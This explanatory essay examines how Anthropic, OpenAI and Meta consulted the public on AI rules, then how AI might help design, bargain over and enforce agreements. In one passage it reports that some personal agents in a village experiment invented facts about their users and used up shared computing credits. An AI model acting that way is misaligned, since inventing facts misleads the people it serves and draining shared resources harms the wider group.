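Public input can change an AI system faster than it can change a law, because a company can write people's views directly into the rules it trains a chatbot to follow. But the company usually picks the questions, turns the answers into rules, trains the system and decides whether to release it. At each step it can filter out what people asked for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all consulted the public about how their products should work, and all three kept the final decision.

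### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Anthropic writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Claude is then trained to give answers like the preferred ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. It also argues that those choices amount to a hidden vote.

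In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether the public could supply the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. The work then went through these steps:

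1. The researchers posted 21 example statements on a modified version of Polis. Seven of them came from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution.
2. Participants voted on at least 30 statements and could then add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly worded to understand, which left 275.
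4. They ranked these by Polis's consensus score and kept the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else about the training the same.

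The cut-off in the fourth step was a consensus score of 0.723. Since the software had found two opinion groups, a statement needed about 85 per cent support in both, or, for example, 95 per cent in one and 77 in the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants choose also govern the model for people who disagree. The high cut-off partly answers this objection because a bare majority wasn't enough. But it doesn't help users outside the United States, who had no vote.

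The researchers' judgement mattered most when they decided which statements were irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because their chatbot couldn't contact the police, and changing its constitution wouldn't have made that possible. That was reasonable in 2023, but many AI agents can now send emails, so a new consultation would have to let people vote on that statement.

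### What changed in the model

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on being easy to understand, and it included a request for flexibility towards people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid.

The two models were almost equally capable. The public's model scored 72.3 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, while the other model scored 72.4 and 85.2 per cent. They differed more on social bias, which was tested with questions that can't be answered from the information given, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including race, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

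Human raters found no reliable difference in helpfulness between the two models. On harm, the models differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, so raters would choose the better one about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their results table, so it isn't clear which model did better.

The public's model also gave answers two to three percentage points less like those of real Americans, whichever political group the researchers compared it with. The researchers think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often. People may want a chatbot to be impartial rather than to answer as they would, so a model based on what Americans said could still answer less like them.

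On factual questions, the public's model was often more forthcoming. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had chosen prompts like this to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

Because the two models differed only in their constitutions, this is good evidence that public input can change behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public asked. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this still needed investigation. The researchers also left the model to choose between conflicting principles. For example, asking an AI to be both friendly and completely objective doesn't specify what it should do when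 an objective answer would hurt someone.

### What Anthropic did next

The public's model was an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. One principle is a small result, but it can be traced from the participants to a chatbot that people use.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public. Landemore is a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies and wants AI companies to consult far more widely, so she isn't a neutral observer. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had interviewed and surveyed people about their hopes and fears, but not about the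 wording of Claude's rules.

One reasonable argument for letting a small team write such a document is that popular statements can contradict each other, and the 2023 experiment could only leave those contradictions to the model. But a company could have experts write the draft and then ask the public about its most disputed passages, which the 2023 experiment suggests would be practical.

### OpenAI's grants

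OpenAI began with its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which in 2023 chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and funded them to prototype ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

One grant paid for the moral graph trial, which the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* presented as a first run of "democratic fine-tuning". Klingefjord and colleagues divide the problem into collecting values, reconciling them and training a model, but their published work covers only the first two. The graph could in principle guide a chatbot, but the trial didn't show that a chatbot trained on it would behave differently.

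OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and "encoding" it into its products. The company promised to run pilots that would use the prototypes in "steering our models", according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules.

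### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

The main study followed in August 2025 and concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. The sample included only people who could read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

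OpenAI showed each participant five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. An AI model wrote three of the answers to represent different opinions about the ideal reply, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good answer, all without reading the Model Spec. Ranking answers can reveal disagreements that asking for principles might miss, because two people who both want a chatbot to be "respectful" may prefer different replies. But OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants couldn't raise subjects it had left out.

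OpenAI then gave its own rules, the Model Spec, to GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons before it responds, and told it to rank the same answers according to those rules. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

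The 80 per cent figure compares people's choices with one model's interpretation of the rules. It doesn't show that 80 per cent of people approve of the rules or that ChatGPT follows them. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document. Ranking the answers again without the Model Spec would show how much.

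### How rankings became proposals

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements between people and the ranker into changes to the Model Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for these disagreements, suggested new wording, and had the ranker try again with it. It kept the suggestions that increased agreement.

Suppose most participants preferred an AI companion's answer that gently suggested seeing friends, but the ranker put a purely sympathetic answer first. The model might generate a sentence telling chatbots to mention human company when a user seems lonely. If the ranker then put the majority's choice first, the sentence would be kept. But this would show only that the sentence makes the ranker's choice match the majority's. Participants might have liked that answer for its warmth and still object to a general rule about loneliness.

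In the human-led version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, opposed it or didn't address it. The researcher noticed things that the software missed, inferring from one conversation, for example, that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects this method to work badly as the number of participants grows, because no researcher could read a million explanations this carefully.

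OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals in either method, and it admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It could have fixed this with little effort by sending each proposal back to the people whose answers had inspired it.

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It says changes were less likely to pass if they affected the higher-ranking rules in the Model Spec, which users can't override. The public therefore had the most influence over default behaviour.

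One change OpenAI adopted concerned political writing. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, party or politician. Both versions forbid content that exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them, so the change clarified an existing rule.

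Many participants also wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because someone could use it to target large numbers of people individually. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already favoured this in principle, but postponed the change until it had done more research and built safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports the same decisions.

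The refusal on political content is consistent with the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in which the company promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. In these examples, OpenAI adopted the public's preferences when they agreed with its existing principles, and delayed or rejected them when they called for looser rules.

### A second round

In January 2026, OpenAI used the same participants' answers in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) to make lists of criteria for 986 prompts. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. Under the resulting shortlist, the chatbot should warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage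 advertisements aimed only at men.

They tested the criteria with 982 people, 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. When the criteria scored one answer higher than another, individuals preferred that answer slightly more than 60 per cent of the time. The criteria predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75 per cent of pairs in the right order. One would expect this difference if individuals vary a lot around a common view.

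Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as a tool for measuring models and studying disagreement, not as new rules for ChatGPT. They also warn that the shortlists often reflect the dominant views among participants. The full lists keep the conflicting criteria. For example, on a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should leave religion out unless the user asks, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context.

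OpenAI's staff still decide what goes into the Model Spec. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. The public can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes. The Spec usually describes behaviour that the company wants up to three months ahead, so the current chatbot may not follow a new rule yet.

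### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's forums gave participants the most opportunity to talk to one another. The company ran the first in 2022 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to policy, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, dealt with generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries. Participants discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how chatbots should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep data.

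This corrects a weakness of the other companies' studies, in which people voted or ranked answers on their own. Someone happy to let a chatbot remember every conversation might change her mind after hearing from a man whose abusive partner goes through his phone.

Changes in participants' opinions don't show that the forums changed Meta's AI. Landemore praises the forums as proof that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she doesn't credit them with changing Meta's AI and describes them as one-off pilots "measuring sentiment". As with the government consultations, nobody can trace a decision to a forum without knowing what Meta had already planned.

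### Who kept control?

| Case | Who chose the questions | Who could reject the answers | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Researchers wrote examples, and participants added statements | The researchers, and then Anthropic when it chose what to release | The votes, and test scores for two models that differed only in their constitutions |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | The text, but there was no public vote to compare it with |
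| OpenAI's study, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Participants' rankings, the Model Spec and tests of whether models follow it |
| Meta's forums, 2022–2024 | Meta and its partners | Meta | No product change that Landemore identifies |

Outsiders can compare participants' rankings with OpenAI's Model Spec, and they can use tests that the company released in March 2026 to check whether its models follow the document. They can't easily show that public input changed the models' behaviour, because OpenAI changes many other things between models. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem by training two models that were identical except for the public input. OpenAI could do the same by training two copies of a small model, one using the Model Spec with the changes that participants inspired and the other using it without them.

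### When is a veto reasonable?

The companies have some good reasons for keeping a veto. OpenAI's participants judged answers to one imaginary user at a time. A political message tailored to one voter may look harmless, but sending a different one to each of ten million voters could do real damage. OpenAI didn't ask participants to consider that, or to weigh erotica against children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent. Companies must also obey the law whatever a survey finds, and their systems can't fulfill some requests.

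These reasons support a veto over particular proposals, but the companies have kept a veto over all of them. It would be hard to argue that safety requires Anthropic alone to decide whether a chatbot should explain the moon landing or refuse to discuss it. Companies can also easily use feasibility as an excuse. They may need more research on erotica, but without a deadline, participants can't tell whether a company is delaying a proposal or refusing it.

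If a company consults the public without committing to act on the results, the consultation may be only publicity, because the company can cite the public when they agree with it and its own expertise when they don't. OpenAI's announcement led with the finding that people "largely agree" with the Model Spec, which lends this concern some support. But OpenAI also released the data, explained why it had refused popular requests and listed the flaws in its method, and a company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have done so. Anthropic likewise produced a real model in its experiment and published results that others could criticise.

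So the charge describes the research too harshly, but it is fair about the companies' promises. None of these exercises appears to have given participants a right to anything, even the explanation that Snohomish County's council promised its residents. A company could keep its veto and still say in advance which rules are open to change and on what grounds it might refuse. It could also let participants approve the final wording, and test the chatbot on the prompts they had ranked, both before and after the change.

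## Can AI help people design rules, strike bargains and keep them?

When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta consulted the public, people said what they wanted and the companies then wrote the rules. AI might also help with the later work of designing rules, bargaining over terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. In 2022, DeepMind researchers made an early attempt at designing rules with AI by training a system to find a way of sharing money that people would vote for.

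### A rule trained to win votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an online investment game for four players. In every round, one player receives ten coins. The other three all receive the same amount, between two and ten coins each depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

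If the rule divides the fund equally, someone who puts in a coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin. Everyone is therefore tempted to keep their own coins and live off other people's, although the group earns most if everybody contributes everything. The researchers compared three standard rules:

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in.
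- The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins that they put in.

Suppose the rich player puts in five of her ten coins and three poorer players each put in all four of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

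Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player puts in five coins and gets back fewer than four, so she has little reason to contribute. Among real players, the poorer ones learned to contribute more under this rule, but the rich ones did not. Under the equal split, contributions fell over time.

Koster and colleagues looked for a better rule in four steps:

1. They collected games played by real people and trained neural networks to imitate how those people played and voted.
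2. An AI system tried out ways of dividing the fund in simulated games with these virtual players. Training reinforced whatever won their votes.
3. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a final set of paid rounds.
4. The researchers added the new games to their data and repeated the process.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the resulting rule rewards people for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The system had no memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers could draw the whole rule as a chart of contributions and payouts. A legislator could inspect a rule like this, unlike most of what neural networks produce.

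The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues also tested it against human referees. They gave 61 former players about an hour's training in dividing the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule by 63.3 to 36.7 per cent.

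These are clear wins, but the AI's rule did not beat its closest rival, the liberal egalitarian rule, in the most unequal groups. Where the poorer players had two or four coins each, it got 47.4 per cent of the vote, which is statistically a tie. Winning votes is also a poor test of fairness to minorities. The poorer players made up three-quarters of every unequal group, so a rule that favoured them could win easily. The researchers acknowledge that the same method could favour a majority at a minority's expense elsewhere, and suggest building protections for minorities into the training goal. They want people to use the method to develop proposals, and reject the idea of an "AI government".

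### Testing rules on simulated people

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng and colleagues used AI to design tax policies in a simulated economy. The simulated workers were AI agents that learned to do well for themselves rather than imitating real people. If this approach works in general, designers can skip the expensive step of collecting human data.

Koster and colleagues compared their rule, which was trained on human behaviour, with a second rule trained on virtual players who simply maximised their earnings. In unequal groups, the second rule neglected the rich player and paid mainly the other three, who held three of the four votes. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the poorer players lost out too. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on human behaviour. The two rules did about equally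 well only when everyone started with the same amount.

Researchers can now fill a simulated society with LLMs, which can break rules as well as argue and trade in ordinary language. But the outcome may depend on which LLM plays the citizens. Fortune (2026) reported on simulations by the company Emergence, in which different models ran societies with the same roles and rules. Claude's society became a largely stable democracy without crime, while Grok's recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. If researchers used these simulations to compare two constitutions, a different model might reverse the result.

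LLMs were poor at predicting the choices Park and colleagues' participants made in economic games, so there is little reason to assume that either society behaved as people would.

Simulated populations seem better suited to finding loopholes. If one agent discovers how to exploit a draft rule, the loophole exists whether or not the agent resembles a person. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to handle the arrival of advanced AI, proposes a tool for this called "charter tech" in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. The tool would read a constitution or company charter, work out who would hold power under it, test it against agents with hostile goals and suggest safer wording. Even if the agents found no loopholes, the charter might not be safe, since people may think of tricks that the agents missed. The tool could also show a would-be autocrat where a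 charter is weakest, so Forethought wants many people to have it.

### Paying for quiet

Even a popular rule will suit some people badly. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took no time, effort or money, the people affected by a nuisance could reach an efficient result by themselves.

Suppose an evening of drum practice is worth £30 to Dan, and a quiet evening is worth £50 to his neighbour Nora. If Dan has the right to make noise, Nora can pay him £40 not to play, and each ends up £10 better off. If Nora has the right to quiet, Dan would have to pay her at least £50 for something worth only £30 to him, so he doesn't play. The evening is quiet in both cases, and the law only determines whether Nora has to pay for it.

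But the neighbours have to find out what each other wants, haggle, and make sure they both keep to the deal. The deal creates £20 of value between them. If the time and embarrassment of arranging it outweigh that, they won't bother, and Dan will go on drumming. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs. They are far higher when a factory's smoke affects 10,000 residents, which is one reason governments pass general rules instead.

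*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes that AI agents could make such bargaining very cheap. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his scheme, everyone has an agent that bargains according to their preferences, which might include tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would set a price for diesel lorries to use their street, and a delivery company's agent would pay it or choose another route. If a woman in labour needed to reach a hospital quickly, her neighbours' agents would drop their prices. Agents for 10,000 residents could also immediately form a group and quote the factory a single price.

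Other researchers share his optimism about costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, predicts that these agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs. Obadia (2026) says in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

Making bargaining easy doesn't settle who should start with which right. Suppose Nora can spare only £20, which is too little to buy quiet from Dan, but would refuse £40 to give up quiet if she already had a right to it. The law then determines whether Dan plays, not just who pays. Krier accepts this and leaves the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. He also wants public funding for poorer people's agents, and wants communities to decide questions about their values by equal votes instead of prices. Under his proposal, the state would still enforce contracts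 and would ban some things however much someone offered to pay, such as making a dangerous pathogen.

The parties also need a reasonable idea of how much harm they are bargaining over. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) argues that Coasean bargaining falters when people are uncertain or disagree about the size of the harm. Nora knows how much the drums annoy her, but residents near a factory may not know what its smoke will do to their lungs in 20 years.

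Holdouts are another problem. If a developer needs the consent of ten homeowners, any one of them can demand a fortune. Krier suggests that the owners form a club. Each would privately state a minimum price, and software would combine these into one offer that pays everyone the same. He argues that honesty would then be the best strategy because asking for more doesn't raise an owner's own payment. But this fails if all ten must consent, because the common price then has to meet the highest minimum, and the owner who stated it can raise the price by exaggerating. Krier's other remedy is to tax people on the price they claim for their property. That discourages exaggeration, but it would also burden an owner who really does value her house that highly.

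### When both sides have a reason to exaggerate

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this difficulty is fundamental. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to themselves, and neither can be sure that a mutually beneficial deal exists. If both act in their own interest, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens unless it sometimes forces people to take part at a loss or uses outside money.

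Dan and Nora can illustrate the theorem. Dan has the right to drum, so he is selling quiet and Nora is buying it. Each person's agent knows only that the other person's valuation is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100. Each agent submits a sealed price. If Nora's offer is at least as high as Dan's demand, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

In a standard solution, where each strategy is the best response to the other, the agents choose these prices:

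Dan's demand = ⅔ × his valuation + £25

Nora's offer = ⅔ × her valuation + £8.33

Dan values drumming at £30, so he demands £45. Nora values quiet at £50, so she offers £41.67. They fail to agree, although £40 would have suited them both. With these strategies, they make a deal only if quiet is worth at least £25 more to Nora than drumming is to Dan. On average, people in their position lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains, and no voluntary procedure that pays for itself can do better in this example.

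A mediator could remove the incentive to lie by charging Nora £30, Dan's minimum, and paying Dan £50, Nora's maximum. The figure each person gives would then affect whether the deal happens, but not their own price. But the mediator would lose £20, which somebody would have to cover.

Instant communication doesn't change this, because the agents still have a reason to misrepresent the truth. But they could still be a great improvement, since losing 16 per cent of the gains is much better than losing all of them because haggling takes too long. The problem disappears if everyone knows that quiet is always worth more than drumming, since the neighbours could then agree on a fixed price in between. Forethought accepts that lying to a mediator will sometimes benefit the liar, but hopes to design AI mediators for which this is rare, brings little benefit or is hard to spot.

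### Does the side with the better agent win?

People who can afford a stronger agent may get better deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then agents traded their belongings on the office messaging system without people approving each deal. In the version where people exchanged the actual goods afterward, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

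In two parallel versions, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

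The participants barely noticed the difference between the two models' deals, giving them average fairness ratings of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was even. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. This suggests that people with weak agents in a real market might not complain or switch. But these participants were volunteers at an AI company trading things they wanted to get rid of, and they might examine a larger deal, such as a mortgage, more closely.

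*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that consumers with weaker agents lose significant sums to stronger ones. But Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a more complicated pattern in 9,840 simulated negotiations between a buyer who knew what demand to expect and a seller who didn't. The simulations used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

Within one company's range, the stronger model usually took the larger share, but a company's best model could still bargain poorly against other companies' models. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to them, while Google's best Gemini model kept 48 per cent. The researchers' instructions to the agents about how patient to be mattered even more, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. But in Anthropic's market, telling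 an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect. The two findings are compatible because Liang and Xu's agents had access to each other's patience settings, while Anthropic's employees mostly gave instructions about style.

Stronger models were better at avoiding bad deals. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. Overall, the nine models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution, and where delay was costly, it destroyed between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains. Only the buyer had private information in this game, so the task was easier than the one in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

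People also have to be willing to let an agent act. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Depending on the game, they could use an AI adviser that suggested offers, a coach that commented on their own offers, or a delegate that traded for them. Only access to the delegate significantly increased a group's total gains, yet 44 per cent of people liked the adviser best and 19 per cent the delegate. People often changed or ignored the adviser's good suggestions.

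People who traded for themselves alongside delegates gained 21.6 per cent more than they otherwise would have, because the delegates proposed trades that benefited both sides. So the spread of strong agents could help people who don't have one, at least in games where there are still large gains to be made from trade.

### A month in a village of agents

An experiment in California in June 2026 tested these ideas outside the laboratory. It offered personal agents to people staying at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village for people interested in technology, science and art. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* names Krier's essay as one of the inspirations for the experiment. The institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that the village had 239 agents.

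The agents were most active as matchmakers. They identified 9,688 possible connections between residents and told people about 572 of them, and 147 of those led to conversations. Residents also created 82 AI personas that divided a $10,000 community fund among proposals such as a sauna, a fellowship and material for 3D printers. One owner said their persona voted largely as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. The residents did not confirm the final allocation before it went on record.

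Some agents invented facts about their users. Together, the agents also used up their shared computing credits, even though each was only working for its own user. The organisers take this as a sign that agents can be loyal to individuals and still cause trouble for the group.

The village shows that a few hundred people will use such agents, at least if they are enthusiasts. It provides much less evidence about Coase's argument, because the organisers did not compare the 147 conversations with the number that would have happened anyway, and they report no deals over noise or other nuisances.

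### From finding a deal to trusting it

Dan could take Nora's £40 and play the drums anyway. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) separates tools that help people find agreements from tools that help them trust one another to keep them. It puts three in the first group:

- *Fast facilitation* uses an AI system to interview the members of a group privately, map their disagreements and revise a proposal until most of them can accept it. The Habermas Machine is an early example.
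- *Automated negotiation* gives each side its own AI delegate. A neutral system hears confidential information from both and searches for a deal.
- *Background networking* looks for people who could help one another, as the village's agents did.

AI arbitration is the simplest of the tools for building trust. An arbitrator would read the contract, collect evidence from each side, explain its decision and release money the parties had deposited beforehand. Either side could pay for a more careful review, and eventually for a human one. This would make small agreements worth making, even over sums like £40 that don't justify going to court.

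Forethought thinks that LLMs can already do basic arbitration, but that no one can yet show they are neutral enough for important cases. LLMs also struggle with conflicting evidence about the physical world, such as whether someone really played the drums on Tuesday. A sensible trial would have an AI arbitrator and a human one decide the same cases, with only the human's decisions counting, and then compare the results.

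### Checking an institution's claims

Forethought's proposal for structured transparency would let the public check what powerful institutions say without reading all their files. Its example is the British Post Office, where the faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Freedom of information requests are easy to evade, and public inquiries are slow and expensive.

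Under the proposal, an institution would regularly deposit its internal records in a secure system run for an oversight body. An AI system would compare them with the institution's public statements and look for contradictions or breaches of normal procedure. For example, it might find hundreds of reports of software errors at an organisation that tells courts its software is reliable. The AI would then alert a human investigator, who would see the finding but not all the records.

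A system that checks this much material can raise more false alarms than real ones, even with a low error rate. Suppose it examines 100,000 decisions, of which 100 are improper. If it catches 95 of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the proper ones, investigators will receive 95 real warnings and 999 false ones. Publishing these warnings unchecked could ruin the reputation of a department that makes no more mistakes than others. Forethought therefore wants people to review the serious cases, and wants institutions to have a right of reply.

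A dishonest institution could also doctor its records before depositing them, perhaps with AI's help. The tool is therefore more reliable when officials are careless or deceive themselves than when they plan a cover-up. Forethought suggests starting with old cases whose internal documents are already public, such as the collapse of the energy company Enron. Oversight bodies could then use the tool on records they already have the right to see. Continuous access to new records would probably require legislation, which the institutions may resist.

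### Monitoring a rival without seeing its secrets

Confidential monitoring is meant for parties that want an agreement but can't let each other inspect their systems. Suppose two companies that make AI companions agree not to design them to keep lonely users hooked. Each suspects that the other will cheat, but neither will show a competitor its code.

The companies could jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would examine one company's data, request anything that seemed missing, and report its conclusions to both companies. It would also report how confident it was that it had seen everything and that nobody had tried to mislead it. The operators would then delete the data and repeat the process with the other company.

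An audit keeps people honest only if cheating has a price. A selfish company will keep the agreement if:

gain from cheating < chance of detection × penalty

If a company could earn an extra £3 million by cheating and the penalty is £10 million, the auditor has to catch cheating more than 30 per cent of the time to deter it. Without a penalty, even perfect detection isn't enough, although the other company can at least withdraw.

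The same approach might help rival countries whose agreements currently fail because neither will accept inspectors. But Forethought considers the most useful versions technically difficult. A company could give the auditor a fake set of files, so the auditor has to be able to tell them from real ones. Both parties also have to trust the computer the auditor runs on, which could secretly keep or leak the data. Early uses are likely to be more modest, such as showing investors that a business is solvent without revealing its detailed accounts.

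### Promises that depend on other people

Some agreements fail because everyone is waiting for somebody else to commit first. Suppose ten neighbours would each gain £150 from a £1,000 fence around a noisy building site. Nobody will buy it alone, and nobody wants to contribute if the others might not.

An assurance contract solves this by making each promise conditional. Everyone pledges £100, and nobody pays unless all ten have pledged. But a neighbour who expects the others to refuse may still not bother. A *dominant* assurance contract also pays the people who pledged if the plan fails. If the organiser promises them £5 each, pledging is the better choice whatever the others do, because it brings a gain of £50 if they all pledge and £5 if they don't. Pledging is always better here because the plan needs all ten pledges. If nine were enough, each neighbour might hope to be the one who gets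 the fence for free.

AI agents could manage many conditional promises at once. Cosmos Institute gives the example of someone who would host a dinner if at least six people wanted to come, or move to a new town if 100 others did. Agents could keep these wishes private until enough of them matched.

Quadratic funding deals with a similar problem when a charity or government has money to add to people's gifts. It adds enough to bring each project up to this total:

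total = (√gift₁ + √gift₂ + … + √giftₙ)²

A hundred gifts of $1 therefore bring a project $10,000, of which the fund supplies $9,900. A single gift of $100 brings it only $100, because the fund adds nothing. Under this rule, many small gifts count as a sign that a project benefits many people, each of whom is tempted to let others pay.

It also makes collusion very profitable. A donor who passes her $100 through 100 friends, or 100 fake accounts, turns it into $10,000. If the fund is limited and the organisers shrink every project's share to fit, her extra money comes out of honest projects' shares. The village's agents could use a system for proving that a real person was behind each account. This defends well against fake accounts, but it doesn't stop 100 real people from agreeing to support one another's projects, and agents could easily arrange such an agreement.

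### What helps neighbours also helps cartels

The main objection to the whole programme is that the same tools can enforce harmful agreements, and Tallinn raised an early version of it in 2017. If the two makers of AI companions agree to keep their prices high instead of protecting lonely users, they can use the same auditor and penalty. Courts don't enforce price-fixing contracts, so cartels usually rely on trust, and each member can profit by secretly undercutting the rest. Confidential monitoring would remove much of that temptation. Forethought also lists crime rings and coups among the possible uses, and worries that people will become more selfish if automated systems replace the social ties that now reward decent behaviour.

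Forethought has three replies. It thinks the benefits are very large, partly because the rest of society could use the tools to organise against cartels and plotters. It expects somebody to build the tools anyway, perhaps with less care. And it considers some of them "robustly good", such as facilitation done in the open and widely available charter tech.

The reply about large groups is partly convincing. A dozen executives can already meet in a hotel room, but a million customers can't, so easier communication should help the customers more. The reply is weaker for monitoring, because distrust among members is often what holds a small conspiracy back, and monitoring could reduce it.

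The claim that someone will build the tools anyway is also least convincing for monitoring. Forethought itself says commercial incentives may not be enough to produce confidential monitoring and structured transparency, so it wants governments and philanthropists to pay for them. A funder who speeds up confidential monitoring may therefore give cartels a tool they would otherwise have had to wait for.

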